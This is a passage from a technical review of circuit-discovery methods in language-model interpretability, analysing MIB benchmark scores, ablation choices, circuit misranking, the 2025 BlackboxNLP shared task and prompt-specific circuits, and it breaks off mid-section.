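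Suppose a method recovers none of the model's performance with up to 5% of the edges and all of it with 10% or more. Its CMD is about 0.074, with 0.049 from sizes up to 5% and 0.025 from those between 5% and 10%. This is better than the 0.14 that EAP-IG-inputs scores for Llama-3.1 on MCQA, even though the hypothetical method fails completely at six of the ten sizes.

Researchers usually care about circuits of those sizes. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges in GPT-2 small. In a larger model, even a small percentage of the edges can be far too many to inspect by hand. By Wu and Barez's way of counting, Llama-3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges, so 5% is about 80,000.

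The same problem can occur with very low scores. A method that recovers nothing at circuit sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% gets a CMD of 0.014, which would appear in a results table as 0.01, the same score as EAP-IG-inputs for Llama-3.1 on IOI. EAP-IG may well do better than this on small circuits, but we can't tell from its CMD.

Spacing the sizes differently wouldn't remove the difficulty. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 small, one with ordinary further training and one trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input embeddings. Both solve IOI more than 99% of the time. The ordinary model has a larger area under the faithfulness curve (0.87 versus 0.60), but it needs 4,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.90 and 16,000 to reach 0.95, while the robust model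 needs only 1,000 and 2,000.

Elimadi's area seems to use a logarithmic scale for circuit size. Both models reach a faithfulness of 0.85 with 1,000 of their 32,491 edges, so if faithfulness stays at that level, the area on a linear scale would be above 0.8 for both. The logarithmic scale gives more weight to circuits of a few hundred edges, where the ordinary model leads. MIB's linear scale would probably have put the robust model ahead. A single area doesn't show where the curve rises, so a researcher who needs a circuit of a particular size should look at faithfulness at that size.

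### How the ablation changes the score

The case for using one ablation for every method, as MIB does, comes largely from Miller and colleagues, who showed in 2024 how much a circuit's score depends on the details of the test. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
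- whether to remove signals from the original run or restore them in the counterfactual run
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They then repeated Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit, changing some of the details:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of components | Substantially higher |
| Replace components' outputs with values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
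| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

Some versions of the score put the circuit above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%. They remark that such results would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

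A circuit can also have a good average score but large errors on single prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores ran to tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can arise when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks the ratio as invalid when the denominator is close to zero. The software also reports several checks on each circuit, partly because of Miller and colleagues' findings.

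The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues' answer key for the compiled model that computes the proportion of x's includes an edge that the model uses only for token positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation. The key is based on zero ablation, but the three methods in their comparison searched using values from other prompts.

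Miller and colleagues made a new answer key for each of the two compiled models, listing only the edges that matter when the replacement values come from other prompts. They also adapted subnetwork probing and HISP to work on edges. ACDC and both adapted methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. In these two models, the earlier errors came from a mismatch between the answer key and the search.

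Using a fixed ablation makes MIB's comparisons consistent, but it favors methods that use a similar ablation to search for circuits. EAP did better when it searched with counterfactual values than with averages or learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because searching with counterfactual values resembles the evaluation. A method built around mean ablation could find circuits that perform well under mean ablation and still score badly on MIB.

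### When the worse circuit scores higher

Even with one fixed test, a researcher may choose the worse of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens. They used four tasks with human-studied circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, the task of giving a phrase's initials) and ten InterpBench tasks with built-in circuits. The two circuits in each pair had the same size, so neither could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

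Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness, $F$, was the negative KL divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and those of the full model, on 100 validation prompts. Held-out behaviour, $Q$, was the share of the circuit's answers that matched the full model's, mistakes included, on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share of years that were late enough. They always measured $Q$ with resampling, which replaces the signals outside the circuit with their values from other prompts. They calculated $F$ under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.

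Call the circuit with the higher $Q$ the better one, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. A misranking is a pair for which

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The two scores can rank circuits differently even on a single prompt. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, so its KL divergence is only 0.007, but it gets the answer wrong. Another gives them 0.90 and 0.10, so its divergence is 0.41, but it gets the answer right. The first circuit is more faithful by $F$ but worse by $Q$.

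In their first experiment, which used no discovery method, Geng and colleagues swapped between one edge and 75% of the edges in each known circuit for randomly chosen edges outside it. For Acronym, they swapped attention heads instead. Under resampling, they found misrankings in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the human-studied tasks, and in 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. The rate for Greater-Than rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation.

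They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, extracted circuits of the same size as the known one, and compared circuits that came from the same method. These are the misranking rates under resampling, with the average loss in $Q$ among the misranked pairs:

| Method | Human-studied tasks | Average loss | InterpBench tasks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
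| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

Geng and colleagues emphasise the range for the human-studied tasks, 13.2% to 24.4%. On those tasks, replacing the KL divergence with a logit difference lowered the overall rate across the four methods only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.4%.

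Most of these mistakes are small. Half of the 959 misranked pairs on the human-studied tasks differed by 0.67 percentage points or less, and only 36 differed by at least 5 points. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement signals, so a circuit gives 300 answers on a task with one answer per prompt, and 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Testing another 100 prompts could easily reverse the order of two circuits that close.

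This may partly explain why EAP-IG has the highest rate on the human-studied tasks. Its circuits for Greater-Than averaged 99.7% on $Q$, so they differ little on that measure. The results show that a small lead in faithfulness is a poor reason to pick one circuit over a similar one. They don't show how often MIB ranks two methods wrongly, because Geng and colleagues compared single circuits from the same method, while MIB compares methods over a range of sizes.

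### Looking for the cause

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute during the test, but some of their inputs come from replaced signals. One circuit may score higher than another because these unusual inputs disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour no better.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits that differed by at least 0.5 points on $Q$ and were misranked on both the validation and held-out prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits and recalculated faithfulness. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. A pair counted as repaired if any one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts.

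They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and this was typically one group of 17 connections. The ranking of two similar circuits can therefore depend on a few signals that belong to neither.

The figure of 96 is weaker evidence about the cause. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some reversals would probably occur even if the restored signals merely shifted the two scores at random. Checking on held-out prompts shows that a reversal is stable across prompts, but not that it corrected a distortion. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no matched random controls. One useful control would be to apply the same procedure to 100 correctly ranked pairs and count how many become misranked. If most did, the repairs would be little evidence that the procedure corrects distortions.

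### Whether held-out behaviour can be the standard

All of these results use $Q$ to measure which circuit is better, and some evidence supports this. The known IOI circuit matches the model's answers 99% of the time, and the ten InterpBench circuits do so at least 97.3% of the time. Damaging a circuit usually lowers its score. Average agreement on IOI was 99.0% after swapping one edge, 66.2% after swapping 20% of the edges and 47.7% after swapping 75%.

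On other tasks, $Q$ is less convincing. The human-found Docstring circuit agrees with the model only 34% of the time, and the circuits from three of the four discovery methods do slightly better on average. In one InterpBench model, circuits still gave the model's answer 90.2% of the time after random edges had replaced 75% of the built-in ones, so a high $Q$ there is little evidence that a method found the right edges. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, and they limit their claim to behaviour.

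A more basic difficulty is that $Q$ also comes from a partly ablated model. When $F$ uses mean or zero ablation, it differs from $Q$, which uses resampling, and Miller and colleagues had already shown that different ablations give different scores. The overall misranking rate for discovered circuits on the human-studied tasks rises from 18.0% under resampling to 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. These differences may reflect only how far each ablation departs from the one chosen for $Q$. If Geng and colleagues had measured $Q$ under zero ablation, resampling might have looked unreliable instead.

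When both scores use resampling, any distortion affects both, and the scores differ only in their measure and prompts. For the 50 resampling cases in the repair experiment, the misranking also appeared on the held-out prompts, so the disagreement there comes from comparing whole probability distributions rather than final answers. Distortion could still contribute, for instance by shifting the probabilities without changing which answer comes first, but $Q$ can't serve as an undistorted standard for detecting it.

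Measuring $Q$ with several ablations would at least show which preferences between circuits depend on the choice of ablation. It would not show how a circuit behaves in its normal surroundings, because any test of a circuit on its own has to replace the rest of the model with something. Any signals left intact may supply information that the circuit could not have computed. Geng and colleagues raise this objection to their own repairs and leave open how to isolate a circuit without changing the conditions in which it works.

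## Which methods score best, and whether the order holds across tasks

Mueller and colleagues ran ten methods and variants on MIB, and EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both of the benchmark's metrics. The table gives CMD (lower is better) followed by CPR (higher is better) for the main methods on the public test split. Exact patching and uniform gradient sampling needed too much compute for the larger models, so the table shows the three model-task pairs on which every method ran. It also gives the average over all 11 pairs for methods that have one. The averages in this section are this report's own calculations from scores published to two decimals.

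| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Average of 11 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.075 / 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.068 / 1.56 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.095 / 1.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | – |
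| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.40 |
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 0.27 |

On CMD, the three gradient methods score similarly, and all score far better than random edges. The type of ablation used during the search matters more than which of the three methods is used. The table shows EAP with counterfactual ablation. When Mueller and colleagues used mean ablation instead, its average CMD worsened from 0.075 to 0.19.

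Uniform gradient sampling is competitive on IOI but falls behind on MCQA, where its CMD is 0.20, probably because MCQA has so few training prompts. But its CPR on MCQA is as good as that of EAP-IG-inputs, so the mask does include edges that help with the task.

Information flow routes, which doesn't intervene on the model, is only a little better than random on average. Its CMD is worse than random on three task-model pairs (IOI in Gemma and Llama, and ARC Challenge in Llama). The exception is arithmetic, where its CMD is 0.22 and its CPR of 0.89 beats EAP's 0.55.

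The method also does well on MIB's one model with a known circuit, where its AUROC of 0.71 matches that of EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner. By faithfulness, though, it ranks near the bottom. With only one known circuit to test against, we can't tell whether the faithfulness scores understate the method's quality or whether this model happens to suit it.

### Why exact patching can lose

Exact patching measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate, but it does not always score better. It has the best CMD for GPT-2 on IOI, 0.02. For Qwen on the same task, its CMD is 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. The private test split gives almost the same figures (0.01 and 0.48), so the difference isn't due to the choice of test prompts.

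One of the two explanations Mueller and colleagues offer is that exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, which makes its scores noisier. Running EAP-IG-inputs on the same smaller set would show how much the number of prompts matters.

The other explanation is that exact patching tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together, for instance when two edges can each compensate for the loss of the other. Uniform gradient sampling varies many edges at a time and reaches 0.03 for Qwen on IOI, which fits this explanation.

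But GPT-2 small has many such interactions too. In MIB's counterfactual for IOI, a third person hands over the apple, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found large joint effects between GPT-2's heads with prompts of this kind. Exact patching still does best in that model. Interactions would explain the failure in Qwen only if they are stronger or arranged differently there, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

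Part of the problem may be how edges are chosen from the scores. For Qwen on IOI, exact patching has a CPR of 1.21, far above the 0.28 of random edges. The CPR circuits take the edges with the most helpful scores, while the CMD circuits take those with the largest scores of either sign. Exact patching therefore seems to identify many helpful edges, and the poor CMD result appears when edges with large negative scores are also included.

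On the model with the known circuit, exact patching has an AUROC of 0.28. Random scores would give about 0.5, so the method systematically ranked true edges below false ones, and reversing its ranking would give 0.72. This looks more like a problem with signs or the ranking rule than a lack of information in the scores.

### Changing the mix of tasks

EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP by only 0.007 in average CMD, and that lead comes from one model-task pair, Qwen on IOI, where EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. On the other ten pairs, EAP is slightly better on average.

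The next table recalculates the average CMD for several mixes of pairs. Each cell gives the public split and then the private one.

| Pairs in the average | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.075 / 0.092 | 0.068 / 0.068 | 0.095 / 0.094 |
| All except Qwen on IOI | 0.068 / 0.086 | 0.073 / 0.073 | 0.103 / 0.102 |
| The seven without IOI | 0.083 / 0.109 | 0.093 / 0.093 | 0.137 / 0.137 |
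| All except Llama on ARC | 0.060 / 0.069 | 0.047 / 0.048 | 0.041 / 0.039 |
| Equal weight for each of the five tasks | 0.082 / 0.098 | 0.083 / 0.084 | 0.129 / 0.130 |

On the public split, EAP overtakes EAP-IG-inputs if we leave out IOI, or even just Qwen's IOI results. If each task counts equally, the two are practically tied. This suggests that the winner depends on how much of the benchmark is IOI.

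This doesn't hold on the private split, where EAP-IG-inputs stays ahead of EAP under every mix in the table. EAP-IG-inputs' scores change by at most 0.01 between the splits, but some of EAP's get much worse. For Llama on ARC Easy, EAP goes from 0.11 to 0.20. Each split has 1,188 questions for that task, so a near doubling is hard to attribute to chance. It is unclear which figure better reflects the method.

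The CMD results don't establish an order between EAP and EAP-IG-inputs. The scores have no error bars, and most of EAP's lead on the public data when IOI is excluded comes from Llama on MCQA, where EAP scores 0.09 and EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.14 on just 50 test prompts. Rounding is a smaller concern, because errors of up to 0.005 in each score mostly cancel in an average.

In both splits, the rank of EAP-IG-activations depends on which model-task pairs are included. It is the worst of the three methods over all 11 pairs, but the best without Llama on ARC. Its public CMD for Llama is 0.30 on ARC Easy and 0.37 on ARC Challenge, compared with 0.13 or less for every other pair. It would rank first in a test of only GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma, but it is a poor choice for work mainly on science questions in Llama.

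The order is more consistent under CPR. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on all 11 pairs in the public split and on nine of 11 in the private split, with both exceptions on MCQA. Its lead averages 0.63 across the public pairs but falls to 0.26 without IOI.

Other methods change rank on CPR from task to task too. Mueller and colleagues also ran attribution patching with integrated gradients on single neurons. For Llama on MCQA, this neuron-level version has the highest CPR of any method, 1.87. For the same model on ARC Easy, it scores 0.26, the same as random edges, although both tasks ask for one of four labelled options. Even on MCQA, it does worse than EAP-IG-inputs on CMD, with a score more than twice as high (0.33).

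### The 2025 competition

The BlackboxNLP competition added methods designed with MIB in mind. Of its three circuit teams, one combined existing methods, one improved how edges are selected, and one scored whole paths through the model.

Mondorf and colleagues present the ensembles in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two EAP-IG variants. This plain average worked better than weighted averages, minimums or maximums. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting values for edge pruning, which then trains a mask over the edges. A hybrid averages four sets of scores, three from gradients and one from the trained mask.

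Brunello and colleagues' path scoring method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a route from the input embeddings to the output. It changes the signals along the route to remove that one route's effect, or to replace it with what the counterfactual prompt would have produced, whereas ordinary edge patching affects every route through the edge.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* labels its results as private-split scores, but its baseline rows repeat MIB's public-split scores. The table below therefore compares the entries with the private-split scores Mueller and colleagues published for EAP-IG-inputs, with CMD again listed first.

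| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.61 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

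Two of these figures look doubtful. The organisers list path scoring's 0.54 under arithmetic but the matching CPR under MCQA, so one of the two values is probably in the wrong column. The 1.61 for EAP-IG-inputs on MCQA is far from its public score of 1.16 and close to Gemma's public score of 1.64, which suggests a similar error.

The hybrid ensemble has the clearest gains. It raises CPR for GPT-2 on IOI from 1.89 to 2.43, slightly above the 2.39 that exact patching reaches on the private split. CMD scores on IOI were already too low to improve much, but on MCQA the hybrid halves CMD from 0.08 to 0.04. MCQA has so few test prompts that this result needs to be confirmed on a larger set.

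Path scoring works about as well as the best methods for GPT-2 on IOI but fails for Qwen on the same task, where its CMD of 0.57 is not far below the 0.72 of random edges. Exact patching shows the same pattern. Both methods remove one edge or path at a time and measure the result. Since both fail in Qwen, it is less likely that exact patching failed there only because it used too few prompts, though two methods on one model are weak evidence.

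#### What better edge selection gained

Nikankin and colleagues, whose paper is also called *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they built a circuit from them. They had noticed that an edge's score can change sign depending on the training prompts. Over ten samples, the sign varied for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen on MCQA.

They tried three remedies:

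- **Bootstrapping.** Draw ten new training sets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and score every edge on each set. Keep an edge only if its 95% confidence interval lies clearly on one side of zero.
- **A minimum share of positive edges.** Reserve part of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest with the largest scores of either sign. With a budget of 100 edges and a share of 0.6, the first 60 must be helpful edges.
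- **Integer linear programming.** Choose the set of edges with the highest total score, subject to the size limit and the rule that every component in the circuit has a way in and a way out.

For CMD they combined the second and third, and for CPR the first and third. On the public test split, each combination beat greedy selection on four of six pairs. The CMD gains were at most 0.003, and the largest loss was 0.010, for Gemma on IOI. Average CMD across the six pairs was slightly worse than with greedy selection (0.077 against 0.075). CPR improved more, with the largest gain for Qwen on IOI, from 2.27 to 2.51.

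The effect of individual remedies depended heavily on the model. On the IOI validation prompts, bootstrapping alone cut Gemma's CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 but raised Qwen's from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues also had to choose the share of positive edges separately for each pair of model and task. A researcher with a new task would need validation data to choose that share, since the best setting for another pair would be a poor guide.

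Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, as it was designed to, but this hardly improved faithfulness. The team concludes that the quality of the scores is now what limits faithfulness, since choosing the best-scoring set doesn't help much if the scores don't accurately reflect which edges matter.

Their competition entry covered nine model-task pairs. On eight of them, its average CMD is 0.034, about the same as the 0.036 for EAP-IG-inputs on the private split. On the ninth, Llama on MCQA, its CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

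Using the wrong baseline matters most for this entry. Its CPR of 1.89 for GPT-2 on IOI is higher than the 1.85 in the organisers' table, but only equals the EAP-IG-inputs score on the private split. For Qwen on IOI, an apparent gain of 0.08 becomes a loss of 0.02. For Llama on IOI, the gain is real, from 2.04 to 2.39.

The team's own figures also differ from the official ones, for unexplained reasons. Its paper gives a CPR of 2.51 for GPT-2 on IOI and 5.45 for Gemma, while the organisers list 1.89 and 3.01. The paper uses the public split, but EAP-IG-inputs scores much the same on both splits, so the gap more likely comes from a difference in software or settings. CPR values from separate papers evidently can't be ranked together unless each paper has rerun a common baseline.

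#### Empty cells and no clear winner

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports 21 of the 55 possible CMD scores for the submitted methods (five methods on 11 model-task pairs). No team submitted circuits for ARC Challenge, or for Llama on ARC Easy. EAP-IG-activations did badly on these pairs, and the parallel and hybrid ensembles both use its scores.

BlackboxNLP allowed partial entries, so a blank doesn't mean that a method failed. The organisers mention memory, running time and limited GPU access before the deadline as possible reasons for the blanks. They did not compare how much compute the methods used.

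The organisers found "no clear winner" because the best method depended on the metric. They report that edge selection had especially strong CMD scores and that the hybrid ensemble had the strongest CPR. Because some scores are missing, it would be hard to name a winner on either metric.

The public leaderboard, which stayed open after the competition, ranks each method by its average score and recalculates when a user filters by model or task. Filtering is essential when methods are missing scores for different model-task pairs. For example, the hybrid ensemble's average CMD over three pairs is 0.03, less than half the 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs over 11 pairs, but EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.043 on the same three pairs.

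### How method papers in 2026 use the benchmark

Three method papers from 2026 show how far MIB has become a common test. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses MIB's IOI and MCQA prompts and both of its scores, but leaves out arithmetic and ARC and adds subject-verb agreement. Of the paper's four models, only GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B are in MIB.

Their method needs no gradients. It runs each of two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model without a prompt and records the difference between the model's final internal states. It then runs the original and counterfactual prompts and checks which components' outputs change between the two in the direction of that difference. This assumes that a component that helps choose "Paris" over "Rome" must write something that distinguishes the two words.

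Saurez and colleagues aim to match existing methods rather than beat them. Their method has a worse CMD than EAP-IG-inputs on all 11 of their pairs, though usually by 0.05 or less. In their rerun of the older methods, EAP-IG-inputs never does worse than EAP on CMD, and it averages 0.030 compared with 0.046 for EAP. This is a clearer order than MIB's public results give.

But the rerun also casts doubt on the result for Qwen on IOI, the model-task pair that decides the order in MIB. Saurez and colleagues report a CMD of 0.05 for EAP on this pair, while Mueller and colleagues report 0.15. If EAP had scored 0.05 on it in MIB's public results, it would have had the better average over all 11 pairs.

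The CPR figures in the two papers aren't comparable. For EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2, MIB reports a CPR of 1.85, while Saurez and colleagues report 0.97. In most rows of Saurez and colleagues' results, CMD and CPR add up to almost exactly 1. This happens when both scores come from the same circuits and faithfulness never exceeds 1. MIB builds separate circuits for CPR, and their faithfulness can exceed 1.

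*S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on IOI sentences from a single template and on acronyms, without using MIB's data or scores. The method learns a mask over attention heads and individual MLP neurons while sorting the important ones into those that transform information and those that mostly pass it on. The paper scores a circuit by disabling it and leaving the rest of the model running, the reverse of MIB's test.

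The order of the older methods changes when they are ranked by how much accuracy drops after their circuits are disabled. For GPT-2 on IOI, disabling the circuit from exact activation patching lowers accuracy by 71%, compared with 13% for attribution patching and 0.2% for attribution patching with integrated gradients. Zheng and colleagues' own method lowers it by 96%. Its circuits are larger, at 76 nodes on average, but disabling random circuits of that size causes no loss, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

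A circuit can score low here and still be able to do the task, because GPT-2's backup heads may take over when it is removed. The result does show that the best method on IOI depends, even for one model, on whether the circuit has to be sufficient or necessary.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues use paraphrases in place of counterfactuals and test more broadly, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They too score by removal, patching the top-ranked components and recording how quickly the output moves away from its normal value as they patch more. They report matching or beating EAP and its variants, but we can't convert their scores to CMD or CPR.

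IOI is the one task that all three papers share.

### A task on which the fast methods failed

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the gradient methods apparently did not find usable circuits. The paper studies how seven language models, from GPT-2 small to models with 7 billion parameters, close brackets in a line of Python. After "print(str(691", for instance, the model should produce two closing parentheses, which all these models write as a single token. The task has four versions, for one to four parentheses.

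In preliminary trials, Rai and colleagues found that fast approximations "such as edge attribution patching" produced no circuits with reasonable faithfulness. They cite the papers that introduced EAP and EAP-IG here. They used exact activation patching instead. To reduce computation, they patched only attention heads and left every MLP block in the circuit. They treated a head at each token position as a separate unit and counted a circuit as faithful if it scored at least 0.9.

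| Model | One parenthesis | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

The table shows how many of these head-and-position units a faithful circuit needed in four of the models. Blanks mark cases where the model never got the answer right. In GPT-2 small, the circuit needs one unit to close two parentheses and 1,264 to close three. The prompt is about a dozen tokens long and the model has 144 heads, so 1,264 is probably more than half of all the units, and a circuit that large hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

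The failure of the fast methods is weaker evidence than a benchmark result because it comes from a remark about early trials, without scores, and the faithfulness measure differs from MIB's. The large circuits in the table also suggest that some versions of the task had no small circuit for any method to find. But the larger models did have small circuits. CodeLlama needed only five units for three parentheses, and exact patching found them.

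This reverses the result for Qwen on IOI, where exact patching did badly and EAP-IG-inputs did well. A researcher who picked a method from MIB's averages would have started with EAP-IG-inputs and might have concluded that the models had no usable circuit for this task.

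## Whether one set of prompts covers one mechanism

A discovery method scores each edge on every prompt, averages the scores, and builds one circuit from the edges with the best averages. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way, but the method doesn't check this. The bracket task gives a reason to doubt it, since GPT-2 small needed a tiny circuit to close two parentheses and a huge one to close three.

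Suppose a model has two routes to the answer and uses each on half the prompts:

| Edge | Score on the first half | Score on the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A circuit of two edges would contain A and B. It would do well on every prompt, although no prompt uses both edges. If only 5% of the prompts depended on B, B's average would be 0.04 and C would replace it in the circuit. The circuit would then fail on those prompts, but its average faithfulness would hardly change.

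### Prompts on which published circuits fail

One way to find such failures is to look at a circuit's worst prompts, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). For each of the human-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts in every combination and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on all million pairs.

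The worst IOI prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly favours "Tiffany". The circuit's top answer is "them", and the only name among its three most likely words is "Daniel", which comes from the counterfactual prompt. "Them" is the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst pairs.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts mention a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, and they offer further evidence for the pattern. The ten worst pairs are weak support for it, because they contain only six different prompts and three of those are about a basketball. In all six, the recipient has a typically female name and the giver a typically male one, while the counterfactual prompts contain only male names. A signal about gender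 from outside the circuit would explain the list at least as well.

Some failures come from the counterfactual rather than the prompt. Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs share the same counterfactual, a Python function with a "file" parameter, and the circuit tends to answer with that parameter. The Greater-Than circuit does much better. Its top answer matches the model's even in its ten worst pairs.

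These pairings were harsher than usual because the counterfactual could also change the object and the place. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the object and place fixed, as the original dataset does, the average divergence on IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59. The circuit still failed badly on some ordinary prompts, confidently repeating the giver's name or taking a name from the counterfactual.

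The answers are clearer evidence than the absolute size of the divergences, which is hard to interpret. In one of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit gives the correct name about four times the probability of any other word, which doesn't fit the reported divergence of 13.5.

A test for rare failures also needs enough prompts. The chance that a random sample of $n$ prompts includes at least one from the worst 1% is $1 - 0.99^n$, which reaches 95% at 299 prompts. MIB's MCQA test split has 50, so it would include none of the worst 1% about 61% of the time.

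### Families of prompts within IOI

Failures on scattered prompts could just mean that the circuit is incomplete. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt and found a more regular pattern. Its method, ACC++, needs one forward pass and no counterfactual. It starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each one, it finds the smaller signals from earlier components that make the head attend where it does, then does the same for the heads that sent those signals.

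They varied the wording of the prompts and the order of the two names in the opening clause, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for prompts that name the recipient first ("Mary and John … John gave") and one for prompts that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John gave"). Wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, however, the circuits formed many small groups according to the wording of the prompts.

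In GPT-2 small, the same name-copying head works in both groups of prompts but receives very different input. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, this signal can't identify the right name, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. The descriptions come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive, but the difference in the signals doesn't depend on them.

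An ordinary edge circuit could miss this difference completely, because it records that one component feeds another but not what passes between them. IOI datasets usually mix both name orders, so the averaged circuit combines the two groups.

Other results on prompt wording are mixed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement split into two groups whose circuits share almost no edges. Wu and Barez compared the circuit from 1,000 averaged IOI prompts with circuits for a single prompt and its paraphrases. With a budget of 500 edges, 66 edges appeared in every circuit.

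In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), by contrast, rewording an instruction changed the circuit no more than drawing new data did. On a task where Qwen2.5 7B rates how far one statement follows from another, circuits from the original and reworded prompts had an edge overlap of 75%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, so the 25% difference between prompts is not evidence that the wording had an effect.

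### One circuit from two tasks

In their 2026 work on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompts are known to differ. They used IOI and three other tasks:

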